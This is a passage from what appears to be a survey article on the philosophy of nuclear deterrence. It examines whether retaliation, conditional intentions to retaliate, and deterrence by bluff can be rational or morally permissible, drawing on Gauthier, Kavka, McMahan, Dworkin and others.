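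A defender who retaliates deliberately is not much like a man who has lost his mind, but Parfit's main point would hold even if Gauthier had limited his theory to dispositions that work through a person's reasoning. The madman's disposition is useful because it stops the robber from threatening him, but this benefit gives him no reason to burn anything. Similarly, a retaliatory disposition is useful because it discourages attacks, and retaliating after an attack cannot secure that benefit.

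Gauthier also argued that people would do better if they accepted his theory of rationality. If they thought retaliation was rational, they could form a deterrent intention by deciding to, without drugs or hypnosis. Parfit answered that this would at most give people a reason to *want* to believe the theory, and that a useful belief can be false. Gauthier admitted that if a demon rewarded people for having false beliefs about rationality, those beliefs would still be false. Parfit also doubted that anyone could come to believe that a pointless and suicidal act was rational just because the belief would be convenient.

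### MacIntosh on changing what one prefers

MacIntosh thought that Gauthier's argument failed but its conclusion was true. In his view, Gauthier and his critics had wrongly assumed that the defender's preferences must stay the same. Suppose the defender prefers whatever causes the least harm. If he would cause less harm by having a different preference, by his own standard he should acquire it. Once he prefers to retaliate if attacked, it is rational for him both to intend to retaliate and to do so.

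This proposal keeps the standard theory of rational choice, on which the defender always does what best satisfies his preferences, but it lets those preferences change. In the example, he at first values an attack without retaliation at 0.5 and an attack with retaliation at 0, but later prefers the attack with retaliation. The proposal also avoids Vorobej's objection, because after an attack the defender judges everything by his new preference and so has no reason to drop it.

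The change of preference that MacIntosh regards as rational is close to what Kavka called self-corruption, since the defender comes to prefer a result with 100 million more deaths. The disagreement depends on whether the advantages of *having* a preference can make the preference itself rational. Parfit's point about useful beliefs suggests that they can't. If someone offered you a prize for preferring headaches to good health, you would have a reason to want that preference, but headaches would be no better than before. MacIntosh's proposal is more plausible if preferences can't be mistaken and rationality consists only in satisfying them. Even then, a person would need a way to change his preferences, since people usually can't do this just by deciding to.

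### What Gauthier changed in 1994

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) still held that it can be rational to carry out an intention at some disadvantage to oneself, but he no longer thought this was true of every intention that had been worth forming. Comparing threats with assurances led him to change his mind.

His example of an assurance involves two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. The neighbour will help with the first harvest only if he believes the farmer will help him in return, and only a sincere assurance will convince him. But the farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he will lose nothing by breaking his word. He values harvesting alone at 5, helping each other at 8, and receiving help without returning it at 10. If he judges each act separately, he will not return the help. His neighbour can predict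 this, so each harvests alone and the farmer gets 5.

Gauthier thought it rational for the farmer to give the assurance and then keep it. The farmer could get 10 instead of 8 by breaking his word, but he could not have sincerely given it while planning to break it. Giving the assurance and honouring it is the best course open to him. When he has to help his neighbour, he can still see that he is better off than if he had given no assurance, since he gets 8 rather than 5.

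In the nuclear example, the same comparison rules out retaliation. A defender who retaliates ends up with 0. If it had never formed the intention to retaliate, it would have expected 0.90, or 0.5 if an attack had been certain. So it can't justify retaliating by saying that the whole course of action, including the retaliation, has left it better off.

Threats and assurances differ in this way because a successful assurance brings about the situation in which one has to keep it, while a successful threat prevents the situation in which one would have to carry it out. The neighbour's help is therefore evidence that giving the assurance was a good idea, whereas an enemy attack shows the defender that the threat failed.

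This was also Gauthier's reason for rejecting his 1984 argument. He had thought that a person should carry out a threat if making it was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. He later objected that such a person ignores what he has learned since making the threat. Before the attack, the person reasonably believed that the threat would leave him better off, but afterward he knows that it didn't. If he retaliates anyway, he persists in a course of action that he can see is leading to disaster.

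#### Policies and apocalyptic threats

The new test also excludes some useful assurances. In another version of the harvest, there is a 20 per cent chance that returning the help will leave the farmer with 0 instead of 8. Giving the assurance still has a higher expected value than working alone, 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 against 5. But if the farmer is unlucky, honouring it will leave him worse off than if he had never given it, so on the new test he should break his word. The only promise he can sincerely make is therefore to help if his luck is good. In Gauthier's figures the neighbour would expect 8 from this limited promise and 9 from working alone, so he refuses, and both lose a worthwhile bargain.

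Gauthier's solution was to let people adopt general policies. A firm might threaten a price war against any competitor that cuts its prices. One such war may cost the firm more than it gains, but the firm may still be better off than if it had never had the policy. Gauthier thought it would then be rational to fight that war. He came to accept some costly threats again, though he suspected they might have no place in a world where everyone was rational.

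Gauthier did not think that a policy could justify what he called an apocalyptic threat, which would bring utter disaster on the person who carried it out. If such a threat failed, the harm from carrying it out would outweigh everything the policy had gained. A rational person who understood this could not sincerely make the threat, even if making it would probably save her. Gauthier acknowledged that if his new account was correct, his earlier defence of deterrence was mistaken. His conclusion is close to Kavka's claim that a good and rational agent can't form a deterrent intention, but Gauthier's argument doesn't depend on the agent being good.

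Gauthier accepted this limitation because he thought no theory could avoid something like it. What seems best before an enemy responds may not seem best afterwards, and a person can't always choose well from both points of view. But his grounds for excluding apocalyptic threats are weaker than they look. Suppose that a state would have been destroyed thirty years ago if it had not adopted a deterrent policy, and that the policy now fails and the state is attacked. Even if it retaliates and brings about its own complete destruction, it has had thirty more years than it would have had without the policy. On Gauthier's test, retaliation could then be rational, although it does nobody any good.

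Parfit used an example with the same structure against a similar version of Gauthier's theory. Two people are on a desert island, and one of them keeps threatening to set off a bomb to make the other his slave. The second person protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats, and this once saves his life. One day the first person really will kill them both unless he gets a coconut. By Gauthier's standard, it is rational for the second person to refuse and die, because his disposition has done him more good over his life than it now does him harm. Parfit could not see why a past benefit should give anyone a reason to die now. The same objection applies to the state that has had thirty years of peace.

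### Kroon on imagined anger

Kavka and the later Gauthier agreed that a rational person can't intend to do something she knows she will have good reason not to do. Kroon (1996) rejected this in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*. He accepted that retaliation would be irrational, but he thought a fully rational person could still intend to retaliate.

Kroon begins by comparing rationality with the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile even if a physicist can describe strange conditions in which it would not break. Similarly, a person may be fully rational now even though she would be irrational if she had Alzheimer's disease. She might even take advantage of such a weakness. Kroon imagines a woman who knows that a certain kind of attack would make her psychotic and dangerous to her attackers. She could be cured but chooses not to be, because the danger deters attackers. Her decision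 seems perfectly rational.

The woman does not *intend* to do what she would do when psychotic. She can't imagine herself choosing those acts. Kroon needed an agent who could, and he thought ordinary anger could make this possible. When a defender considers what she would do after an attack, she imagines her country destroyed after everything she has done to prevent it. This makes her angry, and from within the imagined situation she decides to take revenge. She can recognise this decision as her own because her anger comes from her existing attachment to her country. She then keeps the weapons and makes them easy enough to use, so that her enemies can see she might act on her anger.

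Kroon explained how a rational person might come to retaliate, but he did not think that retaliating would be rational. An attacked defender who stayed fully rational would hold back, while one overcome by anger would no longer be fully rational. Kroon thought it was a matter of luck whether a defender lost her rationality this way, since another with the same intention might never be attacked and so might remain rational all her life. He thought the same account showed that a morally good person could form the intention, and he disagreed with Lewis's view that the officers who have it are partly evil.

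Imagined anger may be an unreliable guide to what anyone would do, since people who watch a violent film often feel braver than they would be in real life. Kroon took this objection seriously and thought it helped explain why American threats to retaliate for an attack on Western Europe were hard to believe. But he expected anger at the destruction of one's own country to be a more reliable guide.

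It is harder to see why the defender's state of mind counts as an intention. Kroon denied that she had corrupted herself, because she still prefers not to retaliate if deterrence fails. But someone who has this preference and merely suspects that she will retaliate in anger seems to be predicting that she will retaliate rather than intending to. Lewis listed the fear of uncontrolled rage among the ways of deterring an enemy without a conditional intention to retaliate, and so without any paradox. Kroon was willing to drop the word "intention" if necessary, since he thought the defender's anger would still be a serious and effective threat. But without an intention, he has no counterexample to Kavka and Gauthier, who had only denied that a rational person could *intend* to retaliate.

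### Dworkin on being entitled to threaten

Gauthier's inference from the threat to the act has a moral counterpart, that if it is permissible to make a threat, it is permissible to carry it out. This is more plausible in ordinary cases. For example, a state that may threaten thieves with prison may also imprison someone who steals. Finkelstein (1999) holds in *Threats and Preemptive Practices* that it is sometimes permissible to carry out a threat that has failed, even if inflicting the same harm was previously forbidden.

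Dworkin allowed that an entitlement to make a threat can carry over to the act threatened, but he denied that anyone is entitled to threaten noncombatants. Gauthier only had to show that the threat would serve the defender's aims, but the moral argument must show that the defender is entitled to make it, which also requires being able to justify it to the people threatened. A thief has no complaint if the state threatens to punish him for stealing, because he can avoid the punishment by not stealing, but a child in an enemy city cannot avoid retaliation, because she has no say in whether her government attacks.

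## Whether an intention one expects never to act on can be wrong

If nuclear deterrence works, nobody fires a missile, so critics can condemn only what the deterring government intended. Defenders of the wrongful intentions principle condemn that intention even though it is never carried out, because they count a conditional intention to destroy cities as an intention to destroy them. McMahan thought the fault of deterrence is the risk that a government will use its weapons, rather than what it intends. Dworkin answered that two policies can put the same people in the same danger and yet differ morally.

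### Conditional intentions and commitment

Kavka argued that the wrongful intentions principle seems to apply to conditional intentions, using the example of a man who intends to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again. The intention would be no less wrong if the neighbour dropped dead while the man was loading his gun, and Kavka thought the same if the neighbour merely happened to stay polite. He concluded that the usual reasons for the principle also support a conditional version, on which it is wrong to intend to do something under certain conditions if doing it under those conditions would be wrong.

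McMahan rejected the case against deterrence built on this principle, but he accepted this step. He thought someone with a conditional intention had made the same commitment as someone with a plain one, and that if he never acts on it, that is only because of events he can't fully control. Such a person may still be slightly less to blame than a murderer, though McMahan thought this might depend on one's view of moral luck, the problem of whether people can deserve more or less blame because of things outside their control.

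If a condition were enough to make an intention innocent, hardly anyone would have a guilty intention. Dworkin observed that most people who intend to repay a loan would not do so if the lender forgave it, and that a doctor may intend to lie to a dying patient, but only if the patient asks. Ferrero (2009) argued in *Conditional Intentions* that nearly all intentions are conditional in this way. Even people who say they will do something "at all costs" would rarely do it if it meant dying.

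Ferrero also argued that a conditional intention places requirements on a person before the condition arises. One of his examples is Donna Elvira in Mozart's *Don Giovanni*, who resolves to tear out Giovanni's heart if he does not come back to her. While she waits for his answer, she has to prepare for her revenge, make sure it is consistent with what she believes is possible, and fit it in with her other plans. Any intention imposes these requirements, so Ferrero concluded that a conditional intention is "no less of a commitment" than an unconditional one, although it commits the person to acting in fewer circumstances.

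Other philosophers see a bigger difference between plain and conditional intentions. Ludwig (2015), in *What are Conditional Intentions?*, holds that a plain intention commits a person to a plan of action, while a conditional intention commits her to a contingency plan. The contingency must affect her interests, she must not yet regard it as settled, and she must be able to find out about it without undue burden. A nuclear attack seems to qualify. But even on this account, a government with a deterrent intention is committed to its plan, unlike a government that orders war plans it has resolved never to follow.

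Klass (2009), in *A Conditional Intent to Perform*, came to the subject from contract law. In one American case, a landlord told a tenant that she meant to buy the lot next door for parking, but she secretly intended to buy it only if she found a tenant for a new building there. Klass calls finding that second tenant a foreground condition, because the landlord treated it as an open question in her planning. Background conditions are those a person assumes will or will not hold, for example that a flood will not destroy the lot. Someone whose intention has a foreground condition can reasonably plan for futures in which she does not act, and she is under less pressure to arrange the means of acting than someone with an unconditional intention.

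This difference does little to excuse a nuclear power. The landlord could wait to arrange payment for the lot until she had found her new tenant, but a government can't wait for an attack before it builds submarines and trains their crews. Ferrero allows that someone who thinks a condition very unlikely may do only the minimum needed to stay able to act. For nuclear retaliation, that minimum includes a working arsenal and people ready to fire it.

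These accounts explain how firmly a conditional intention commits someone to acting, but that is not enough to show that the intention is wrong. Two people can be equally committed to killing, one if he is insulted and the other if there is no other way to stop a massacre, and most people would judge them very differently. Ferrero notes that the conditions people place on their intentions reveal something about their character and affect how much we blame them. So a government's reasons for its deterrent intention could still matter, even if the fact that the intention is conditional does not.

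### Wanting the intention without wanting the act

A government wants a deterrent intention only for its effect on the enemy, so it need not want to retaliate. Kavka inferred that someone who tries to form such an intention need not desire to do evil, either as an end or as a means. That person does, however, accept some risk of ending up doing it.

Deterrent intentions differ from ordinary plans for events the planner hopes will never happen, such as a family's plan to shelter in the cellar if a tornado comes. The family's plan doesn't make a tornado less likely, and if one comes, they will have every reason to carry it out. A deterrent intention makes an attack less likely and, in the cases Kavka had in mind, the defender has conclusive reasons not to carry it out if the attack comes anyway.

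Ferrero argues that people carry out an intention only by doing what they intended to do, and that once the condition can no longer arise, the intention is moot. On this view, a government that intends to retaliate if attacked does not carry out its intention by preventing the attack. Someone might think it does, and so argue that a successful deterrent intention is harmless because the government fulfils it without hurting anyone. This argument treats the intention as an intention to make an "if A, then B" statement true, which in elementary logic it is whenever A is false. A common counterexample is a nurse who intends to change a patient's dressing if he is still alive tomorrow. Killing him would make the statement true, but it would not carry out her intention. Ferrero suspects that her professional duties may explain why the idea that it would seems so odd, but he rejects the logical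 reading anyway.

Klass defends the logical reading, at least as an account of how conditional intentions affect a person's deliberation. But that reading would not make a deterrent intention innocent, because if the enemy attacked despite the threat, retaliating would be the only way left to fulfil the intention on either reading.

A deterrent purpose is also not enough to excuse an intention to do wrong. Suppose that the man in Kavka's example hates the thought of killing and forms his intention only to keep his neighbour polite. Even if this works perfectly, his intention still seems wrong. An exemption for deterrent intentions would therefore have to depend on what they prevent as well as on their purpose. The doctoral thesis *Nuclear Deterrence and Wrongful Intentions* (1989) explores a limited exemption, under which the principle might not apply in certain deterrent situations.

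Dworkin agreed that someone with a deterrent intention need not value carrying it out, but he thought forming it still shows what the person is prepared to do. Such a person may retaliate merely to keep his word, or because he thinks the attacker deserves it. The person is still willing to kill, although his lack of any desire to do so counts in his favour.

### McMahan's dilemma

McMahan considered three explanations of why it might be wrong to intend a wrong act. One is the consequentialist explanation that the intention makes the act more likely. But a consequentialist who has weighed all the likely effects of a deterrent intention, good and bad, no longer needs a separate principle about intentions.

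Others had argued that the intention corrupts the people who hold it. The philosopher Stanley Benn thought that officials would damage their moral natures by forming it, and that the public support they needed would corrupt the whole society. McMahan found it bizarre to object to nuclear deterrence because it might harm Ronald Reagan or Margaret Thatcher. He thought the main victims were the people who would die if deterrence failed. He also thought Benn exaggerated the damage to society, since most citizens didn't think about the policy. He suggested that if intending murder is a sign of corruption, this is because the intention is already wrong.

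The remaining explanation, which the argument against deterrence has to rely on, is that the intention is wrong in itself. McMahan challenged this explanation with a dilemma he also used against the American bishops. If the ban on the intention is not absolute, good consequences may override it, and if it is absolute, successful deterrence must be as wrong as nuclear war.

McMahan granted that a nuclear war would be more evil than deterrence, but he didn't think this removed the difficulty. He considered unpremeditated murder less evil than premeditated murder, but thought people had just as strong a duty to avoid it. By the same reasoning, someone who believes in an absolute ban on the intention behind deterrence should be as determined to end deterrence today as to prevent a nuclear war.

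Dworkin replied that two acts can both be impermissible without being equally wrong. In his example, someone has to choose between firing a pistol with six bullets at a baby and firing one with five. Everyone would prefer the second, but it is still forbidden. Similarly, a person who had to choose between risking a nuclear war and fighting one should choose the risk, though Dworkin thought neither would be justified.

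This is a good answer to the second half of McMahan's dilemma, but the pistol example doesn't help show that intentions matter. If each pistol has six chambers and the gunman spins the cylinder, the baby has a one in six chance of surviving a shot from the pistol with five bullets and no chance of surviving one from the pistol with six. The two choices therefore differ in risk, which is what McMahan thought important.

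### Sinceria and Incertia

Intending an act normally makes it more likely, so it is hard to tell whether people object to the intention or to the danger. McMahan separated the two by imagining two countries, Sinceria and Incertia, that face the same hostile nuclear power. Each would probably suffer a nuclear attack without a deterrent. Neither is a democracy, and a few people in each control a small arsenal.

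The leaders of Sinceria, an imaginary country, intend to retaliate if attacked. The leaders of Incertia, another imaginary country, have heard the argument against deterrent intentions and deliberately avoid deciding what they would do. They think retaliation would be wrong, but they know they might launch their weapons anyway under the pressure of an attack. They try to hide their indecision, but the enemy senses it, so it is more likely to attack Incertia than Sinceria.

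McMahan gave no figures, but invented ones show how the example works. The chance that a country will use its weapons in retaliation is the chance of an attack multiplied by the chance that the country will retaliate if attacked:

- Sinceria: 1 per cent × 95 per cent = 0.95 per cent
- Incertia: 5 per cent × 40 per cent = 2 per cent

Incertia is less than half as likely as Sinceria to retaliate if attacked, but it is five times as likely to be attacked, so it is more than twice as likely to use its weapons. To be less likely overall than Sinceria to use them, Incertia would have to cut its chance of retaliating from 40 per cent to below 19 per cent without making an attack any more likely.

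The argument from intention implies that Sinceria acts wrongly and Incertia does not, although Incertia is more likely to commit the act assumed to be wrong. McMahan found this absurd. He also imagined the reverse case, in which a lone leader's bluff causes his officers to form the intention without any danger that they will act on it.

Kenny could object that Incertia's leaders are not innocent, since they have not ruled out retaliation. On his version of the argument, both countries do wrong. But this doesn't explain why Incertia's policy seems worse, if it does. To explain that, Kenny would also have to consider the danger.

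A strict absolutist has another answer. If forming the intention is already a serious wrong, then Sinceria's leaders have certainly done wrong, and they can't excuse it by saying that it makes them less likely to kill people later. Someone who believes that lying is always wrong would likewise refuse to tell one lie today to avoid being tempted into three tomorrow. This answer is consistent, but it assumes that the intention is wrong in itself, which is the claim McMahan was challenging. His example works best against people who consider the intention the most important fact about a nuclear policy. Someone who thinks that the intention and the danger both matter can agree that Incertia's policy is worse overall.

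### McMahan's principle about risk

McMahan wanted to replace the argument from intention with one that opponents of deterrence could still use. He proposed that, other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing something wrong. He added that it is wrong to support a policy that carries such a risk, particularly one that allows others to do wrong in one's name. Any nuclear deterrent that the citizens of a democracy could support would create some risk that their government would use the weapons with their authorisation. McMahan concluded that, other things being equal, it would be wrong for them to support it.

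It may sound strange to say that people *risk* doing something on purpose, since they can decide not to do it. McMahan answered that some people risk becoming aggressive when they drink, and that someone with a violent temper risks killing somebody when he buys a gun. Kenny had complained that defenders of deterrence treat their own future massacres like bad weather. McMahan also treats a future choice as a risk, but to condemn the people who take that risk rather than excuse them.

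His principle tells people to avoid the risk that they themselves will use nuclear weapons, not to minimise the risk that anyone will, so it is not consequentialist. Some defenders of deterrence had claimed that it is the surest way for a state to avoid using its own weapons. McMahan called this absurd, because a state that got rid of its weapons could not use them.

His principle therefore gives Sinceria a reason to disarm as well as a reason to prefer its own policy to Incertia's. The strength of the reason to disarm depends on the alternatives. In the example used earlier to explain Kavka's argument, the risk principle counts against the intention to retaliate, because that intention raises the government's own chance of committing mass murder from 0 to 1 per cent. But the intention also reduces expected deaths by 18 million.

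McMahan admitted that considerations like this could override his principle if the expected consequences of disarming were much worse, so the first half of his dilemma also applies to his own argument. Still, his view better explains why the size of the danger matters. On his view, a very safe deterrent is less objectionable than a dangerous one, whereas an absolute ban on the intention forbids both. Lewis thought that forming a deterrent intention could be right, but he also allowed that it might be wrong for an independent reason, such as being too risky.

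### Dworkin's two missile-deflection devices

Dworkin did not think risk explained everything. To test this, he compared several real and imaginary policies, including a machine that retaliates automatically. His most useful comparison is between two devices that would deflect enemy missiles.

The first device, the autoretaliator, which Dworkin borrowed from Kavka, takes control of an incoming Soviet missile half the time and sends it to a target chosen in advance. The United States could choose the ocean, but it chooses Soviet cities and announces this to discourage an attack. The second device, the bounce-back, also works half the time, but it can only return a missile to its launch site. The United States knows that many Soviet missiles stand near cities, so it can foresee that the device will kill many civilians.

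Suppose that the Soviet Union fires 100 missiles, all from sites near large cities. Either device would send about 50 of them back, and about the same number of civilians might die. The United States would not fire a weapon of its own in either case. If the devices are equally good at preventing an attack, someone who looks only at risk has no reason to object to one more than the other. But Dworkin thought that the bounce-back was permissible and the autoretaliator was not.

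He explained the difference by asking what the United States would do if Soviet civilians became safer. With the autoretaliator, it would have to choose new targets if the Soviet Union moved its people out of the cities, or find a way through if the Soviet Union built a missile defence. The plan works only as long as civilians are at risk, so it gives the United States a reason to keep them at risk. But if the Soviet Union moved its missiles to remote bases, the United States could leave the bounce-back unchanged. The device would still return the missiles, and far fewer civilians would die.

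Ordinary nuclear deterrence, like the autoretaliator, uses the danger to civilians as a means of influencing their government. The bounce-back creates a similar danger, but as a side effect of defending against missiles. Dworkin compared the problem to self-defence. If someone throws a grenade into your house, you may throw it back at him, but it is much less clear that you may throw it into his neighbour's house.

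Dworkin acknowledged that his view has awkward consequences. If the bounce-back device could only send missiles to Switzerland, he thought he would have to permit that too, because Soviet civilians are no more responsible for the attack than the Swiss are. He also asked, without answering, whether one may deflect a missile aimed at a town of 80,000 people if it would return to a city of 8 million. Even if intentions matter, a good intention can't justify every foreseen death, and permitting this deflection would be hard to reconcile with the rule of proportionality, since the device would endanger a hundred people for each person it protected.

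McMahan's and Dworkin's principles are easier to combine than their disagreement suggests. McMahan forbids people to risk doing *wrong*, so applying his principle requires knowing which acts are wrong. If deliberately sending a missile to a city is murder, and returning it to its launch site is not, his principle also counts more heavily against the autoretaliator. But he would object to the chance that the murder will happen, whereas Dworkin would object to the plan itself because it needs civilians to be in danger. McMahan's objection therefore weakens as an attack becomes less likely, while part of Dworkin's remains.

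#### Justifying the danger to the people who face it

Dworkin allowed that people may sometimes conditionally intend to do what they would otherwise have no right to do. For example, the state could fine drunk drivers and use the money to treat people injured in accidents those drivers did not cause. Without a rule announced in advance, it would have no right to take their money for this purpose. The rule is fair because the drivers know about it, can avoid the fine, and have no right to drive drunk. Civilians in an enemy city have no such way to avoid retaliation.

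A government might instead argue that deterrence makes the enemy's civilians safer, because fear of nuclear escalation prevents conventional wars that would kill more of them. Dworkin knew of no evidence that settled whether this was true. He also objected that the argument assumes the deterring state would otherwise take too little care to spare civilians in a conventional war. And he considered the argument paternalistic, since it would justify endangering people for their own good without their consent. He thought such paternalism reasonable only within a community whose members can control those who hold power over them, and the enemy's civilians have no such control.

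Even a real benefit might not justify the policy to Dworkin, because he thought that exposing someone to intentional harm is a special kind of wrong. But his best evidence for this is the comparison between the two devices, which depends largely on how their owners would behave. A government that will retarget its missiles whenever civilians move to safety is more dangerous to them in the long run than one that will not. This future danger could explain much of the difference, even if the intention is not wrong in itself. To rule out this explanation, one would have to imagine that neither the enemy's population nor its missiles could ever move. The autoretaliator would probably still seem worse to most people, though less clearly so.

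### Double intention

Another way to defend deterrence is to admit that the intention to retaliate is immoral but deny that this makes the whole policy immoral. *Analysis of the morality of intention in nuclear deterrence*, a doctoral thesis, proposes a "principle of double intention", under which an undertaking that requires an immoral intention may still be moral. The principle is based on the doctrine of double effect and assesses people who form an immoral intention partly by their larger purpose in forming it. The thesis concludes that people who practise nuclear deterrence may be justified under certain conditions.

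The comparison with double effect is less helpful than it looks. That doctrine can excuse bad side effects but not bad means, and a government in Kavka's special deterrent situation needs the immoral intention as its means of preventing an attack.

A defender of double intention could say that harmful acts and bad intentions differ here, because an intention that nobody carries out kills no one. But then whether the intention is permissible depends mainly on how likely the government is to carry it out and how much good the intention does meanwhile. The principle of double intention would become hard to distinguish from the claim that the intention is a lesser evil, which McMahan already described in the first half of his dilemma.

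### Whether intentions affect permissibility at all

Some philosophers think the dispute gives intentions too much importance. Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, argues that the intentions with which people act never in themselves make an action permissible or impermissible. Intentions may reveal a person's character and affect whether he deserves praise or blame. They may also be evidence of something else that matters, since a vicious character can be a sign that someone is likely to harm people later.

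One of Markoč's examples is a person who saves a drowning child only to become famous. The rescuer's motive isn't admirable, but it would be strange to conclude that he shouldn't have saved the child. Markoč rejects the doctrine of double effect, and he would presumably also reject Dworkin's reason for treating the two devices differently. He thinks that several popular arguments for his own view fail, and that the best evidence for it is that nobody has given a satisfactory argument for the opposite view.

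His distinction applies to Kavka's example of the neighbour. When Kavka says that the man who intended to kill his neighbour is as bad, or nearly as bad, as a murderer, he is judging the man. It doesn't follow that forming the intention was an impermissible act, or that it would still be impermissible if it saved millions of lives. Someone who shares Markoč's view could therefore accept everything Kavka says about the man's character and still reject the wrongful intentions principle.

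Finnis, Boyle and Grisez would not accept this separation. They hold that deciding to kill is itself an act, and that it is wrong whatever happens afterwards. Dworkin likewise treats forming an intention as a mental act that can be wrong because of the kind of act it is. The drowning child example does not refute them, because the rescuer's bad motive accompanies a separate act that is plainly good. In deterrence, the dispute is about whether the decision to retaliate is itself permissible, and that decision may be the only act to judge.

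## Deterring by bluff

A government could avoid the decision to retaliate by bluffing. It would build the weapons, train the crews and threaten its enemy as a sincere government does, but it would secretly have decided never to fire. The enemy would not attack if it believed the threat, and the government would not retaliate even if the enemy did attack. At no point would the government have intended to kill civilians. The paradoxes would then disappear, since they arise only when preventing the attack requires a real intention to retaliate.

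### What a bluff costs

A bluff is still a threat, and it is dishonest. McMahan distinguished the principle that it is wrong to *intend* what it would be wrong to do from the principle that it is wrong to *threaten* it. A bluff violates only the second. He saw a moral presumption against deceit but thought it would be absurd to condemn deterrence by pure bluff for being a lie. Someone who thinks lying is never permissible would have to condemn it, though as a far smaller wrong than intending to destroy a city.

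A bluff can also fail in a way that a sincere threat can't, because the enemy may find out. In the example used earlier to explain Kavka's argument, the intention to retaliate lowers the chance of an attack that would kill 100 million people from 20 to 1 per cent, and expected deaths from 20 million to 2 million. A bluff that the enemy believed would also lower the chance of an attack to 1 per cent, but nobody would retaliate, so expected deaths would be only 1 million. If d is the chance that the enemy sees through the bluff, expected deaths are:

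(1 − d) × 1 million + d × 20 million = (1 + 19d) million

This is less than 2 million if d is below 1/19, or about 5 per cent. A defender who cares only about saving lives should therefore bluff if he is at least 95 per cent sure of keeping the secret. A defender who also thinks the intention to retaliate is wrong in itself might bluff even if he is less sure.

### Who can bluff

Kavka thought bluffing was usually promising, except for poor liars, groups that decide collectively, and defenders whose shrewd opponents know them well. A cabinet, for example, would have to share the secret among its members, any of whom might reveal it. An opponent who has negotiated with a president for years may guess what the president could not in good conscience do. In *Paradox of Deterrence*, Clark thinks a bluff would probably be ineffective in a democracy.

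In *Devil's Bargains*, Lewis calls an objector who recommends pretending to intend retaliation "misguided". Kavka's paradox concerns a defender whose pretence would probably fail. Advising him to pretend is like advising a stranded man who can't swim to swim ashore.

Kavka suggests that a defender bluff while trying to form the real intention. On the same figures, this makes sense only if the bluff is weak. Suppose the enemy has a 20 per cent chance of seeing through the bluff, so that expected deaths are 4.8 million. If the defender also has a one in ten chance of making himself sincere, expected deaths fall to 0.9 × 4.8 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.52 million, which is 280,000 fewer. But if the enemy had only a 2 per cent chance of seeing through the bluff, bluffing alone would mean 1.38 million expected deaths, and a defender who succeeded in becoming sincere would raise them to 2 million.

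### Crews and voters

A leader may be able to bluff, but other people would have to launch the missiles. *Nuclear Deterrence by Bluff* (1962), an article in the Catholic journal Blackfriars, credited Kenny, then a priest, with noticing that a recent collection of essays against nuclear weapons had not quite refuted the theory that governments were bluffing. It is very hard to prove what a government secretly intends. The article argued that the essayists should have discussed the people who operate the weapons instead. If these people have to be ready to fire at ordinary cities at a moment's notice, they cannot psychologically avoid having an immoral intention.

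McMahan made the same objection to the deterrents of the 1980s. If everyone in the chain of command were bluffing, or had not decided what to do, the enemy would soon discover it. The armed forces therefore have to choose people partly for their willingness to obey and train them to fire on command. They could not tell their officers to avoid thinking about the order to fire. Politicians could not campaign on a promise to bluff either, so citizens who vote for nuclear deterrence authorise their leaders to intend retaliation.

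Some churchmen nevertheless took positions that seem to require a bluff. According to The New York Review of Books, the French bishops appeared to hold in 1983 that the West had to threaten the Soviet Union with mass destruction but that carrying out the threat would be sinful. That year Cardinal Basil Hume, the head of the Catholic Church in England and Wales, wrote in The Times that nothing could justify using nuclear weapons against civilian targets, but that deterrence was acceptable for a time and that servicemen deserved praise for maintaining it. In *The Logic of Deterrence*, Kenny granted that deterrence without use is consistent in theory, because retaliation cannot make a deterrent work once it has failed. But he doubted that the weapons would still deter if a government announced this policy in advance. Hume also put servicemen in an impossible position, since he praised them for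 being ready to carry out an order that his principles required them to refuse.

### McMahan's lone leader

McMahan invented a case that avoids all of these practical difficulties. He imagines being the elected head of a country with nuclear weapons, who can decide alone whether to keep a deterrent during his term. A hostile power will probably attack with nuclear weapons if he does not keep one, but the chance of an attack is negligible if he does. He finds the thought of using the weapons so abhorrent that he can confidently predict he never would, and nobody can release them without him. He deceives the enemy and everyone below him in the chain of command into believing that he would use them.

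The leader's bluff would probably save millions of lives, with no risk that anyone would fire the weapons. McMahan thought the leader would have a duty to bluff. Yet his officers would sincerely intend to fire on his order, so the policy would involve an intention that opponents of deterrence regard as absolutely forbidden. McMahan found it absurd to condemn the policy for this reason.

An opponent might say that only the officers do wrong, since they are free agents and the leader is not responsible for their intentions. McMahan answered that voters in a democracy are in the same position as this leader, because they too cause others to form the intention without forming it themselves. If the leader is innocent, voters do nothing wrong by demanding a nuclear deterrent, and only the officials who maintain it do wrong. To condemn the voters, an opponent would need to add the principle that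 it is wrong to cause others to do wrong or to intend to do wrong, and this principle would also condemn the leader.

The leader does differ from the voters in that he knows nobody will fire. But this is a difference in risk, so it supports McMahan's view that the danger is what matters. McMahan acknowledged an odd result of his own principle about risk, which permits the leader to bluff but forbids his citizens to support him, presumably because they would think they were authorising a real massacre.

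Objecting to an intention that endangers nobody is less absurd than McMahan suggests. Suppose an undercover policeman befriends a lonely young man and persuades him to plant a bomb that the policeman knows is a dummy. Nobody is in danger, but most people would think the policeman had wronged the young man by making him willing to commit murder. In the leader's case, it is hard to accept that this wrong should outweigh millions of lives. That case therefore counts against treating the ban as absolute, but it doesn't show that other people's intentions are morally unimportant.

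### Intending only to obey

Dworkin held that forbidden acts need not be equally wrong, and he judged the leader mainly by his unwillingness to injure innocent people. The leader lies to his officers, but anyone who defends bluffing must already accept that lying is sometimes permissible. Dworkin argued that the officers intend to obey their superiors, not to retaliate. Obeying means giving up some of their autonomy, but soldiers in every army do that, whether or not their leader is bluffing.

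The claim about the officers is hard to maintain. Someone who intends to obey orders usually also intends to do particular things if ordered to. A nurse who intends to follow a surgeon's instructions intends to hand him a scalpel if he asks for one. Dworkin himself says that people show a conditional intention partly by making sure they will be able to act if the condition is met. A missile crew spends most of its working time doing this, by guarding the equipment, practising the launch and waiting for the order.

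A vague intention to obey might escape the wrongful intentions principle if the person had no idea what the order would be. A recruit who swears to obey his officers does not thereby intend to shoot prisoners. He probably assumes that nobody will ask him to, and he may refuse if someone does. But a missile officer's job is to carry out one particular order. Promising to obey other orders too does not excuse him, since a man who agrees to kill whomever his employer names is no less guilty than one who agrees to kill a particular person.

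Some officers might have no wrongful intention because they do not know the target and believe it is military. Others might secretly have resolved to refuse. But if they had all resolved to refuse, the whole chain of command would be bluffing, and McMahan thought the enemy would discover this.

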